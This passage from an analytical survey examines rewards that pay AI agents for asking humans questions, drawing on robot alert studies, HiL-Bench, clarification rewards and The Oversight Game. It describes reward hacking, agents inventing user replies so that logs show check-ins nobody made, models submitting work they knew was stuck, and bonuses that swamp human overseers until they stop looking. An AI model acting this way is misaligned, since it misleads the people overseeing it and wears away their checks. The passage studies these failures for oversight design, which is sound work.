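Of the experiments in these studies, the one in the second row comes closest to an ablation, which removes one component, here the bonus, to see what it contributed. Without the reward for useful questions, the robot asked more questions and did no better than choosing an object at random. A well-targeted bonus can therefore reduce needless contact. However, the simpler reward also gave the robot less encouragement to explore, so the comparison doesn't isolate the bonus's effect.

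Even with the full reward, the robot asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed. The small penalties help explain this. An extra question reduced the reward by 0.06, including the step penalty, while completing the task added 10. Ignoring the other rewards and the delay, an extra question was worth asking if it raised the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. When the researchers allowed up to four extra questions without penalty, both the success rate and the number of questions went up. Because $U$ was capped, the robot couldn't keep increasing its reward by asking useful questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* applies a similar idea to coding agents, giving 0.3 for a needed question and −0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one.

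### A robot that alerts a human teammate

Another study tested its robot with real people as well as simulated ones. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a policy to decide when a robot exploring difficult terrain should alert its operator. The operator could then place a waypoint on a map to guide it. The reward had these components:

| Event | Reward |
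| --- | --- |
| The robot explores new ground during a step | +1 |
| The robot explores no new ground during a step | −1 |
| It sends an alert, and the operator's help leads to progress | 6 to 11, depending on the progress |
| It sends an alert, and the operator's help leads to no progress | −1 |
| It sends an alert, gets no help and progresses anyway | −1 |
| It sends an alert, gets no help and remains stuck | +1 |

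The bonus in the last row rewards the robot for asking even if nobody answers. This makes sense for teaching the robot when an alert is justified, since the robot isn't at fault if the operator doesn't respond. But the robot can earn the bonus without any human involvement.

The rewards for successful help are also much larger than the reward for progressing alone, which could encourage a robot to get stuck so that it would be rescued. This policy couldn't do that, because it controlled only the alerts, not the robot's movement, and it learned from recordings of 134 earlier runs. A robot that learned to navigate under the same reward might well learn to get stuck on purpose, much as Singi and colleagues' agent learned to go to places where it could get help. Jiang and colleagues didn't test a version without the rewards for asking, so their study can't show how much those rewards affected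 the number of alerts.

In simulation, the researchers compared the new policy with three others: a fixed rule that sent an alert when the robot stopped moving or exploring, a rule based on predictions of whether the robot would recover alone and whether help would work, and a simpler learning method. Models of experts and novices, based on data from 27 people, simulated the human operator. With expert help, the robot explored 232 square metres under the new policy and 199 under the fixed rule, with the other two in between. The new policy also did best with novice help, at 217 square metres against 190 for the fixed rule.

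The researchers then asked 20 people to supervise a real four-legged robot while also checking the labels on objects it had detected. Each person did three 10-minute sessions, one without alerts, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned policy. The robot explored an average of 569 square metres without alerts, 596 with the fixed rule and 678 with the learned policy. The learned policy sent fewer alerts than the fixed rule (10.7 against 17.0), and a larger share of them led to an intervention followed by progress (63% against 47%). Participants reported the lowest workload with the learned policy, though their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between conditions.

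These are good results for a teammate that needs occasional directions. They are less informative about oversight, because the researchers measured exploration and not whether participants understood what the robot was doing. Some participants said that alerts reduced their need to keep watching the robot. That is useful when the robot sends an alert for every problem, but experiments on automation complacency suggest that people who watch less closely would be more likely to miss a problem that triggers no alert. The robot study didn't test this.

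### Helpers that never tire

Apart from those 20 people, nearly all the helpers in these experiments were programs. The CoinRun mentor could make mistakes, but unlike a person, it couldn't get bored or distracted. Jiang and colleagues' simulated operators varied in skill but always responded immediately, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Zhang and colleagues tested an imperfect teacher by distorting the object outlines it supplied, and their agent's success rate fell by an average of 12 percentage points.

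*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives more weight to the limits of human attention. In its mathematical model, several agents share one person who is available only some of the time and can answer one question per period. The model assigns separate costs to interrupting the person and getting an answer, and an agent can withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. The best question to answer next depends on what else is in the queue, so agents that each consider only their own uncertainty will coordinate badly. The paper's scheduling method reduced total costs by 18 to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. However, the person in the model always answers correctly, no matter how many questions they have already answered.

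The earlier formula shows why that assumption matters. If the helper is right with probability $h$ instead of always, asking is better when

$$p < h - \frac{c}{2}$$

If the penalty for asking is 0.2 and the helper is right 80% of the time, the agent should ask only when its confidence is below 70%. An agent trained with a perfect helper would ask whenever its confidence was below 90%, even though it would do better alone between 70% and 90%. If it trained with the real helper, it would learn to ask less as the answers got worse.

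A bonus weakens that correction. With a bonus of 0.2 and the same helper, the threshold is 90%, so the agent asks even when its own answer is more likely to be right than the helper's. A large enough bonus will keep the agent asking even if the helper gets worse.

Reflex approval rarely occurs in these experiments, because the helper usually has to provide a move, a location or a fact. A person could answer "yes" to every question about which cup they want, but the robot would then often bring the wrong one and lose the reward for success, because the simulator records which cup is right. When an agent asks permission to do something risky, the training process often has no independent record of what the person should have said.

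## Paying a coding agent for useful questions: HiL-Bench

Developers can reward an agent for asking the right questions if somebody has written down in advance what it will need to know. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) did this for coding agents in *HiL-Bench*. Working at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, they removed details from programming tasks, recorded what they had removed, and trained a model with a reward for every question that recovered a missing detail. This is probably the closest that experiments with coding agents have come to a bonus for asking, although a language model answers the questions in place of a human.

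### How the benchmark works

The full paper, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, describes 300 tasks. Half involve changing the code of a large software project, and half querying a database in SQL. Annotators took the tasks from two existing benchmarks and introduced 1,131 gaps, an average of 3.8 per task. About 42% of the gaps are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

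The agent can send questions to a tool called ask_human, which uses a language model (Llama 3.3) to compare each question with the recorded gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the answer the annotators wrote. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers several gaps gets the answer to only one, so the agent can't recover everything by asking for "more details".

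The annotators had to choose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing or searching, such as an exact timeout in milliseconds but not a common default like port 8080. Existing models had to fail at least 95% of the time without the tool, and at least one had to succeed almost 90% of the time when given all the answers. A failure therefore usually means the agent lacked information it could have asked for.

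Agents discover most gaps only after they start work. On the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had to ask its questions without looking at it. If agents had been required to check in just once, before starting, they would have missed most of what they needed to ask.

The benchmark scores questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines precision (here, the share of questions that hit a gap) and recall (the share of gaps that the questions hit):

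$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions that find four of them. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that finds the same four gaps with four questions scores 88.9%.

The measure may have a loophole, because a reworded repeat of a good question still seems to count as relevant under the paper's definition. If so, the first agent could add 50 such repeats, raise its precision to 54% and score 64.5% without learning anything new.

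### Results with and without full information

The paper's main results table gives these pass rates, meaning the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, option to ask | Software, full information | Software, option to ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
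| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

In the paper's text, the best scores with the option to ask are 38% for SQL and 12% for software, which differ slightly from those in its table. By either set of figures, the models lost most of their ability to finish the tasks, even though they were told that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should ask about anything they couldn't resolve.

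Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures and found a different pattern in each family of models. The GPT models mostly missed the gaps and continued with wrong assumptions. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a database column called "economic_resilience" even though, according to the documentation, it didn't exist. Gemini detected more gaps in the SQL tasks but asked about them too vaguely. It asked 6.6 questions per task, and only 36% of them addressed an actual gap.

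Claude often realised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. In SQL runs where it had no way to ask questions, it did this in 45% of the 20 failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. The small sample and the lack of a way to ask make that figure less damning, but the share was still 40%, again of 20 failures, when Claude could ask.

Those models date from around spring 2026, and newer ones do much better. On the leaderboard of *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. GPT 6 Astra had 65.3. The score column has no label, but it is almost certainly the pass rate, because GPT-5.3 Codex's score of 4.3 matches its overall pass rate of 4% in the paper, not its Ask-F1 of 28%.

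Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper, so the scoring or the set-up has probably changed. The best model on the leaderboard now scores about twice as high as Opus 4.6. When it has to ask for missing information, it does roughly as well as the spring models did when given all the information.

The newer models pass so many tasks that they must be finding nearly all the gaps in most of them, unless they have become much better at guessing. The ranking doesn't show how many questions they ask. A model that asks four exact questions could have the same pass rate as one that asks thirty, but the second would demand much more of the person answering.

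### What the reward pays for

The researchers trained a model on a reward with two parts. Each question earns 0.3 if it hits a recorded gap and −0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats one already answered. At the end of the task, the model also earns the share of the gaps that it found. The paper's appendix adds the parts together without weighting them:

$$R = 0.3\,g - 0.1\,w + \frac{g}{k}$$

Here $g$ is the number of gaps found, $w$ is the number of wasted questions and $k$ is the number of gaps in the task. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model then solves the task.

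For a task with five gaps, the totals are:

| Behaviour | Per-question rewards | Coverage | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 questions, finds 4 gaps | +1.2 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| 50 questions, finds 4 gaps | −3.4 | +0.8 | −2.6 |
| 20 questions, finds 5 gaps | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

A flat bonus of 0.3 per question would have reversed the order of the second and third agents, giving 1.2 for four exact questions and 15 for fifty mostly useless ones. Repeated questions might inflate Ask-F1, but each one reduces the actual reward by 0.1.

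The reward also determines how sure the model should be before it asks. If a question has a probability $p$ of hitting a new gap, the per-question rewards alone make it worth asking when

$$0.3p - 0.1(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 25\%$$

But a hit also raises the coverage reward by $1/k$, which lowers the threshold to

$$p > \frac{0.1}{0.4 + 1/k}$$

This is about 17% with five gaps and 14% with three. A model trained to maximise the full reward should therefore be willing to waste about five questions for each one that hits. That is reasonable in the benchmark, where one unfilled gap usually means failure, but a person might find it tiresome. The penalty of 0.1 isn't based on any measurement of how much a wasted question burdens the person who reads it.

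The researchers also withhold the coverage reward if the model finds no gaps, to prevent it from learning never to ask. This changes nothing, because the share of gaps found is already zero in that case. The reward for a hit gives the model a reason to ask, but the model can learn this only if some of its early questions succeed.

### What the training achieved

The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, separately on 120 SQL tasks and 120 software tasks. They then tested both versions on 30 new tasks of each kind:

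| | Before training | After training on the other kind of task | After training on the same kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask-F1, SQL | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Ask-F1, software | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Pass rate, SQL | 11% | – | 24% |
| Pass rate, software | 1% | – | 7% |

Both precision and recall improved, so the model wasn't just asking more questions. The higher pass rates are encouraging because the reward didn't include them. But the test had only 30 tasks, so a rise from 1% to 7% is about two more tasks solved.

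Training on the other kind of task produced a bit less than half of the improvement in Ask-F1. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, and not just habits suited to SQL or software. The transfer suggests that the model learned something general, but it could have been something simpler. Every task in the benchmark contains several gaps, and the same tool answers questions about all of them. A model could therefore do better on both kinds of task by learning that something is always missing and that the tool responds to specific questions.

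Testing the trained model on complete tasks, where the right number of questions is zero, would help to distinguish these explanations. The paper doesn't report such a test. CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, shows why it matters. Its developers trained a model on questions about financial tables, of which only 16% were ambiguous. The model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. If the test questions had the same mix, only about 39% of its requests concerned an ambiguous question:

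$$\frac{0.16 \times 0.87}{0.16 \times 0.87 + 0.84 \times 0.26} \approx 39\%$$

An agent in ordinary use may get mostly complete instructions, so a habit of asking that helps it in HiL-Bench could lead it to ask mostly needless questions.

### The human in the loop is a language model

HiL-Bench resists question spam because the annotators knew which questions were worth asking before the agent started. The tool does not tire, like most of the simulated helpers in the robot experiments. Its answers come from a record that human annotators wrote and checked. It recognised 91% of the relevant questions in a test against human judgments, so it makes some matching errors.

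The results therefore show that a reward can teach a model to ask better questions, but not whether a person would pay attention to them or what would happen if the answers got worse. If a real person hastily answered "use whatever you think best" during training, the model would still lack the missing information, but a reward based only on the question would count it as a hit.

Agents also never have to queue for the tool. Wang and colleagues modelled several agents sharing one person and found that an agent with more work it can do independently may have reason to ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits. Asking sooner is efficient for the agent but increases demand on the person.

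Most of the questions in HiL-Bench are requests for facts, such as a threshold, a format or a definition. Someone who answers them learns a little about what the agent is building and makes it more likely that the agent builds the right thing. But they may not learn whether the agent is about to delete the wrong files. The agent would be rewarded for asking about that danger only if someone had listed it among the task's gaps.

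### Paying for information without a list of gaps

In real work, nobody has a complete list of what an agent will need to ask. One substitute is the user's true goal. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to write clarifying questions for customer-service agents in a simulated shop, and also tested it with a simulated airline. They rewarded each question by how much the exchange raised the model's estimate of the probability of the true goal:

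$$R = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\right]$$

Here $G$ is the true goal, written as $L$ tokens (words or parts of words), $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ is the question and $A$ is the reply. If the exchange raises the typical probability of each token from 50% to 60%, the reward is $\log(0.6/0.5)$, or about 0.18. The reward is exactly zero if the model asks nothing and about zero if the reply is uninformative, so the model gains nothing from contact for its own sake. A distracting reply can make the reward negative.

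This works only if the simulated user is fairly unhelpful. Deng and colleagues warn that if the user reveals the goal in response to any vague question, the model tends to hack the reward instead of learning to ask well. They used a strict user who gave details only when asked specific, relevant questions. Many real people would answer "Can you tell me more?" by explaining everything, so a model that learned from them might learn to ask vague questions.

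*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) also uses a strict user. It rewards the agent for questions to the user that reduce uncertainty about the goal, and extends the reward to queries to a separate verifier that reduce uncertainty about the right next action. The agent can therefore get some information without interrupting anyone.

Deng and colleagues' training reduced the average number of questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. Success rose from 14.9% to 17.8%, almost the same as the 18% the agent achieved when it had the user's full intent from the start. The gain in success is small for a test of 165 tasks, so the fall in the number of questions is the more convincing result. The researchers also tried rewarding questions that another language model rated highly. That version asked 2.9 questions per task and succeeded 13.2% of the time, worse than the 15.4% the agent achieved with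 no clarification.

CIGAsk likewise needs the right answer during training, but it combines the information reward with something much closer to a flat bonus. The model gets 0.3 for asking at least once when a question is ambiguous, and −0.3 for failing to. It also gets −0.3 for asking when the question is clear, and nothing for answering a clear question directly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* reports what happened when the researchers removed each part:

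| Version | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score after asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both rewards | 87% | 26% | 0.77 |
| Information reward only | 17% | 4% | 0.73 |
| Bonus and penalties only | 76% | 17% | 0.70 |
| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.66 |

The answer score measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one, with 1 as a perfect match. The bonus was the main reason the model asked questions, and the information reward made those questions more useful. A bonus for asking can therefore help when it depends on a reliable label showing that a question is needed. Human annotators provided those labels here.

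Without the bonus, the share of the model's questions that failed was about twice as large. Most often, the model either restated the query or wrote a question and then made up a plausible reply instead of waiting for the user. A log that counted questions and answers would record the made-up exchange as a check-in, even though the model had consulted nobody. The researchers also subtracted 0.3 for malformed questions.

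When the researchers replaced CIGAsk's frozen predictor with the model in training, so that the model scored its own exchanges, the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous questions and its answers got much worse. Deng and colleagues also let the model score itself but reported steady progress, so self-scoring doesn't always cause trouble. It is still a risk, because training also changes how the model scores itself.

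Other methods try to judge questions without using the right answer. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer a query before and after a simulated reply, groups the answers by meaning, and favours the question that most reduces their spread. If four interpretations are equally likely and the reply leaves one, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to zero. But it would fall just as far if the reply were wrong and all the models answered in line with it.

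*InfoPO* doesn't require a known answer either. It measures how much a reply changes the agent's next action by comparing the probability of that action given the real reply with its probability when the reply is replaced by "No information found". To discourage vague questions, *InfoPO* adds a reward for completing the task, which gets more weight when attempts at the same task differ in how well they succeed.

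With both rewards, 59% of the highest-rewarded turns were targeted questions and 12% were generic ones. When the researchers removed the task reward and rewarded only influence, one model's average score across the benchmarks fell from 0.481 to 0.319, slightly below its score of 0.326 before training. The method still needs a measure of whether the task succeeded, even though it doesn't need a list of good questions.

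*Asking What Matters* uses the complete version of a software issue as its answer key. Another language model judges whether each question asks for something the short version left out. The developers had to block several easy ways to earn the reward. A model could ask about a fact the issue already stated, such as the exit code. It could also reuse broad questions about software versions that suit almost any issue, or ask about internal details that no user would know. The reward checks each question for repetition and generic wording before checking whether a user could answer it.

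Without the last check, the coding agent solved 24.4% of issues, compared with 36.8% with the full reward and 22.4% with no questions asked. Even the fully trained model scored only 0.37 out of 1 for how answerable its questions were, about the same as GPT-5, so a real user probably couldn't have answered many of them.

A company could build a similar answer key from its own finished projects by recording where staff had to correct an agent and what question would have prevented the mistake. The key would leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, and a useful question that wasn't in it would look irrelevant. An answer key for when to ask permission would be harder still to build, because a finished project doesn't usually show which of the agent's actions a careful person would have refused.

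## What a bonus for asking does to the person who answers

A person, unlike the simulated helpers in most of these training experiments, may decide that an agent's requests aren't worth reading. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the agent asks, which depends on its reward. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati jointly model the agent's choice of whether to ask and the person's choice of whether to read the request. Their model penalizes the agent for asking, but the effect of a bonus can also be calculated from their numbers.

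### How the game works

The agent has already learned a task, and its behavior is fixed. At each step it proposes an action, such as moving one square or sending an email. A separate control layer, which the researchers train, then decides whether to *play* (carry out the action) or *ask*. At the same moment, the person decides whether to *trust* or *oversee*.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
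| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The person can replace the action or shut the agent down |

If the agent asks and the person trusts it, the result is the same as if it hadn't asked, so the model allows rubber-stamping. If the agent plays, meaning it acts without asking, the person can't override it. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be too costly or impossible. Safety therefore depends on the agent asking and the person overseeing at the same step.

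Both players receive the same reward:

$$R = -\lambda V - c_{\text{ask}} A - c_{\text{over}} O$$

Here $V$ is 1 if an unsafe action goes ahead, $A$ is 1 if the agent asks, and $O$ is 1 if the person oversees. In the simpler of the two experiments, the penalty $\lambda$ is 50, and asking and overseeing each subtract 0.1 from the reward. If an action has a probability $p$ of being unsafe, asking and overseeing together subtract 0.2 but avoid an expected loss of $50p$, so they are worthwhile when $p$ is above 0.4%. An agent trained on this reward therefore has a reason to ask about dangerous actions even without a bonus.

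Theorem 1, the paper's main guarantee, applies when an agent switches from asking to playing in one situation. If the switch doesn't lower the agent's own total reward, it doesn't lower the person's either, provided two conditions hold. First, the game must be a Markov potential game, which means that when either player alone changes strategy, that player's total reward changes by exactly as much as a score common to both players. Second, the ask-burden assumption must hold, which means that, apart from the common score, the person doesn't benefit from being asked more often. A supervisor who earned a fee for every request would probably violate this assumption.

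When both players have the same reward, both conditions hold automatically and the theorem is almost trivial, because anything that raises one player's total raises the other's by the same amount. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as requirements that a designer can build into the system. They also describe a version in which the players have different rewards and both conditions still hold. In that version, the person can only approve an action or shut the agent down, and the whole penalty for each request comes out of the person's reward.

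Theorem 1 protects the person from an agent that acts alone too readily. It doesn't cover a switch from acting alone to asking, which a bonus encourages.

### What the players learned

The simpler experiment takes place in Lavaland, a grid of 10 by 12 squares. The researchers trained an agent to follow dirt paths to a goal, then put lava across the paths in three places. The simulated person could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so overseeing a request meant replacing the proposed move with a random safe one. Both players intervened at about half of the steps at first and at 28% by the end of training. Over the same period, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero.

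In another version, only the agent was penalized for asking and only the person for overseeing. The agent lost 0.05 for each request, a tenth of the 0.5 the person lost each time they oversaw. The players still learned to avoid every violation, but the agent asked at about 40% of steps and the person oversaw at about 32%. At least a fifth of the requests therefore went through unexamined.

The more realistic experiment used 144 tasks in which an assistant works with tools such as email, smart locks and payment services, and the user has left out something important. In one, the user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without giving an amount or saying whether to buy or sell. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 3. A language model with 30 billion parameters played both the agent and the person, with separate training for each role. Training raised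 the share of risky steps at which the agent asked from about 85% to 99%, and lowered the share of safe ones from 40 to 50% down to 4%, so it mostly removed needless requests.

The model playing the person read the same description of each step as the agent, so it could recognise a risky step without being warned by the agent's request. Risky steps were also common, at about two of the ten or so states in a typical task. A person supervising a real agent often can't see what the agent has seen, and may have to read hundreds of harmless requests to find a dangerous one.

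### Replacing the cost with a bonus

*The Oversight Game* doesn't examine a bonus for asking, so the following calculation is not from the paper. It uses the paper's Lavaland values of 50 for a violation and 0.1 for overseeing, but changes one rule so that the person sees each request before deciding whether to look into it, as people do with permission prompts. The person can't tell a dangerous request from a safe one without looking into it.

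Let $q$ be the chance that a request is dangerous. Approving it without looking loses $50q$ on average, and looking costs 0.1. If looking always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

$$50q > 0.1, \quad \text{so} \quad q > 0.002$$

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 steps, one of which is dangerous. It asks at 20 steps, including the dangerous one, if it is penalized for asking, but at every step if it gets a bonus for asking.

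| | With a cost for asking | With a bonus for asking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 20 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a request is dangerous | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Person's loss from looking at every request | 2 | 100 |
| Person's loss from trusting every time | 50 | 50 |
| Better choice for the person | Look | Trust |

The bonus has produced 50 times as many check-ins, and the rational response for the person answering is to approve them all without scrutiny. A dangerous action then goes ahead even though the agent asked about it.

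If the person's effort in looking doesn't reduce the agent's reward, any positive bonus makes the agent ask at every step. A request about a safe action earns the bonus and changes nothing else. Even an agent that foresees that the person will stop looking does better by asking every time, although it loses 50 when harm occurs. With a bonus of 0.2, it would earn 99.8 by asking 499 times, the most it can ask while keeping the person looking. Asking 1,000 times would earn it 200, or 150 after the loss of 50 for the harm.

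The calculation assumes that the person knows how common danger is, uses the same weights as the reward, never blocks a safe action and recognises every dangerous one. If looking prevents only a share $h$ of the harm, the threshold rises to $0.002/h$. For $h = 0.5$, the person should look only if more than one request in 250 is dangerous. Many safe requests could also reduce $h$ through the prevalence effect. A designer would need measured catch rates, such as those for permission prompts in coding agents, to find the actual threshold.

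The size of the harm matters just as much. With a penalty of 5,000, the threshold is one request in 50,000, so a rational person would read all 1,000 requests. The bonus would waste a lot of their time without ending the oversight. In practice, the oversight might end anyway if people stop looking carefully for something they rarely find.

### When a request stops being a warning

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, analyses a similar game in which the agent knows something the person can't see. In Tong's main example, an operator supervises a warehouse robot that wants to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors can show that a bracket is failing, but the operator has no access to them. The retrieval is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that it is failing,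 so the expected value is

$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$$

This is positive, so an operator who doesn't treat a request as evidence will let the robot go ahead. The operator would stop it only if the chance of a failing bracket were above about 34%. The robot then has no reason to ask, because asking has a downside and wouldn't change the outcome. If the robot asks only when it has detected a failing bracket, and the operator knows this, the operator will take a request as proof that the bracket is failing and stop the retrieval.

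That works only while the robot doesn't ask about sound brackets. If it asks whether or not the bracket is sound, the operator learns nothing from a request and the estimated chance goes back to 30%. In Tong's model, asking carries a penalty of 100, so requests about sound brackets only make the team worse off. A large enough bonus would make the robot ask whatever its sensors showed, and the operator would approve the retrieval that topples the shelf. Tong recommends designing the interface so that requests are credible, or "scarce and therefore informative".

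An operator who ignores requests may still correct the wrong estimate. Tong also shows that the operator can learn from the results of past retrievals and eventually start to oversee, but in the warehouse this means learning from dropped items and blocked aisles.

### How much of the guarantee survives

A bonus that only the agent receives makes the two players' rewards different. *The Oversight Game* has a weaker guarantee for this situation, Proposition 2, which allows each player's reward to differ from a shared reward by up to $\kappa$ at every step. If a switch from asking to playing doesn't lower the agent's total, the person's total can fall by at most

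$$\frac{4\kappa}{1 - \gamma}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is how much the next step's reward counts compared with the current one. When it is 0.99, a reward of 0.1 at every step adds up to $0.1/0.01 = 10$ over the long run. For a bonus of 0.1, the limit on the loss is therefore 40. The penalty for a violation is 50, so even this small bonus weakens the guarantee enough to allow a loss four-fifths that size. If only the agent's reward differs, the same proof gives a limit of 20, which is still substantial. The proof also works for a switch from playing to asking, so the limit applies to the behaviour that a bonus would encourage.

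This is an upper bound on the loss, and the actual loss can be lower. In the version of Lavaland where each player bore its own costs, $\kappa$ was 0.5, so the bound was 200, or four violations, but the trained players committed none. Proposition 2 gives very little assurance that a small bonus is safe, though it doesn't show that one is dangerous.

### Why the bonus changes the best policy

Reward shaping can change which policy is best. In a 1998 case, researchers rewarded an agent for progress towards a goal while it learned to ride a bicycle. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

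Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that avoids this problem, now called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the designer adds

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent earns extra reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it by moving back, so going round in a loop gains nothing. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short derivation. Over a run of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the total addition is

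$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent doesn't choose its starting state $s_0$, and discounting shrinks the other term towards zero as the run gets longer. Every policy therefore receives the same addition in the long run, so the best policy doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of addition is safe in general. As *Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem, for any other addition there is some task where none of the policies that are best with the addition are still best without it.

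A bonus for every request doesn't have the safe form. When the person trusts the agent, asking and playing carry out the same action and lead to the same next state, so any potential would add the same reward to both, but the bonus adds reward only for asking.

A designer could avoid this by treating "waiting for an answer" as a separate state with a potential of 1 and giving every other state a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would gain 0.99 by asking and lose 1 when the wait ended a step later. Discounted by one step, that loss is also 0.99, so the two cancel. The added reward might help an agent discover during training that it can ask. But once the agent had learned the best policy, it would ask no more often than it would have without the added reward.

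Supporters of a bonus could fairly reply that they want to change the best policy. If the task reward leaves out the harm an agent does, the best policy may be never to ask, and a potential-based addition to the reward can't correct that. A bonus can, but the agent is then trained to maximise the bonus too, so the designer has to expect requests made only to earn it.

A bonus for asking may also affect how long the agent takes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that when a task has an end, a bonus at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed finish. An agent that earns 0.1 per request could gain by splitting one job into ten small ones and asking about each. A one-time bonus doesn't build up this way, but it can still change which course of action scores best.

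Designers could also phase the bonus out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method by Behboudian and colleagues that shrinks the added reward during training until it no longer affects the best policy. This could suit the agent in *Asking for Knowledge*, which never learned that questions were useful. But if the remaining reward gives the agent no reason to ask, it may stop asking once the bonus is gone.

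The original theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that feedback in current systems shifts while the agent learns. A bonus that depends on a person's replies could shift in this way if the person answers less carefully as requests pile up.

### Several agents and one person

One agent's requests also affect everyone else who needs the same person. In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent that lacks information can search past records or submit a question, which carries a fee for the interruption.

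In one worked example, the person is available half the time and there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer. If they do, each search finds it half the time. Each search costs 0.1, and each period of delay costs 1. The fee then determines how long the agent keeps trying by itself:

| Fee for asking | When the agent asks | Chance that its next search would succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
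| Up to 1.5 | At once | 30% |
| 3 | After 1 failed search | 21% |
| 8 | After 3 failed searches | 8% |
| 60 | After 6 failed searches | 1% |

In this model, an agent with no fee already asks immediately, so a bonus couldn't make it ask sooner. But a bonus would remove the designer's way of getting the agent to check the records first. The model also allows only one question per task, so agents can't invent extra questions to earn a bonus.

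When an agent asks a question it could have answered itself, another agent may have to wait. Suppose two agents can do nothing more until the person replies, and each period of delay means a loss of 4 for the urgent task and 1 for the other. The person should answer the urgent question first. Since the person is available only half the time, the second agent waits an extra two periods on average, a loss of 2. An agent trained only on its own reward has no reason to take that loss into account.

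Wang and colleagues tested a rule called Always Ask, under which agents never search but submit a new question whenever none is pending. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its total cost averaged 31% above the lowest possible. The excess was 6% when the person was always available and 60% when the person was available a quarter of the time. Agents earning a bonus for asking would probably do worse, because Always Ask at least makes agents wait for one answer before submitting the next question.

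They also ran a small test in which language-model agents chose suppliers and a script played the person. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, a policy that counted the delay to other agents asked an average of 3.0 questions per set of four tasks, while one that ignored the delay asked 4.0. Counting the delay cut costs by an average of 11%, but there were only ten sets and the saving varied widely among them.

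More questions can sometimes be better, however. In another of the model's examples, the chance that the person would have to answer rose from 50% to 75% when the agent could withdraw a question after finding the answer. The total cost still fell slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, because the agent could ask early and get on with other work. A penalty that only reduces the number of questions would discourage asking early.

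In this model, needless questions cause only delay and expense, but the earlier calculation suggests that they can also lead the person to ignore other agents' requests. Suppose one agent makes 20 requests and another, which earns a bonus for asking, makes 1,000, and one request from each is dangerous. If the person can't tell which agent sent a request, the chance that it is dangerous is 2 in 1,020, or 0.196%. This is just below the 0.2% threshold, so the person should stop reading both agents' requests. Labelling each request with its sender would fix this, because the person could keep reading the first agent's requests and ignore the second's.

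### Capped and conditional bonuses

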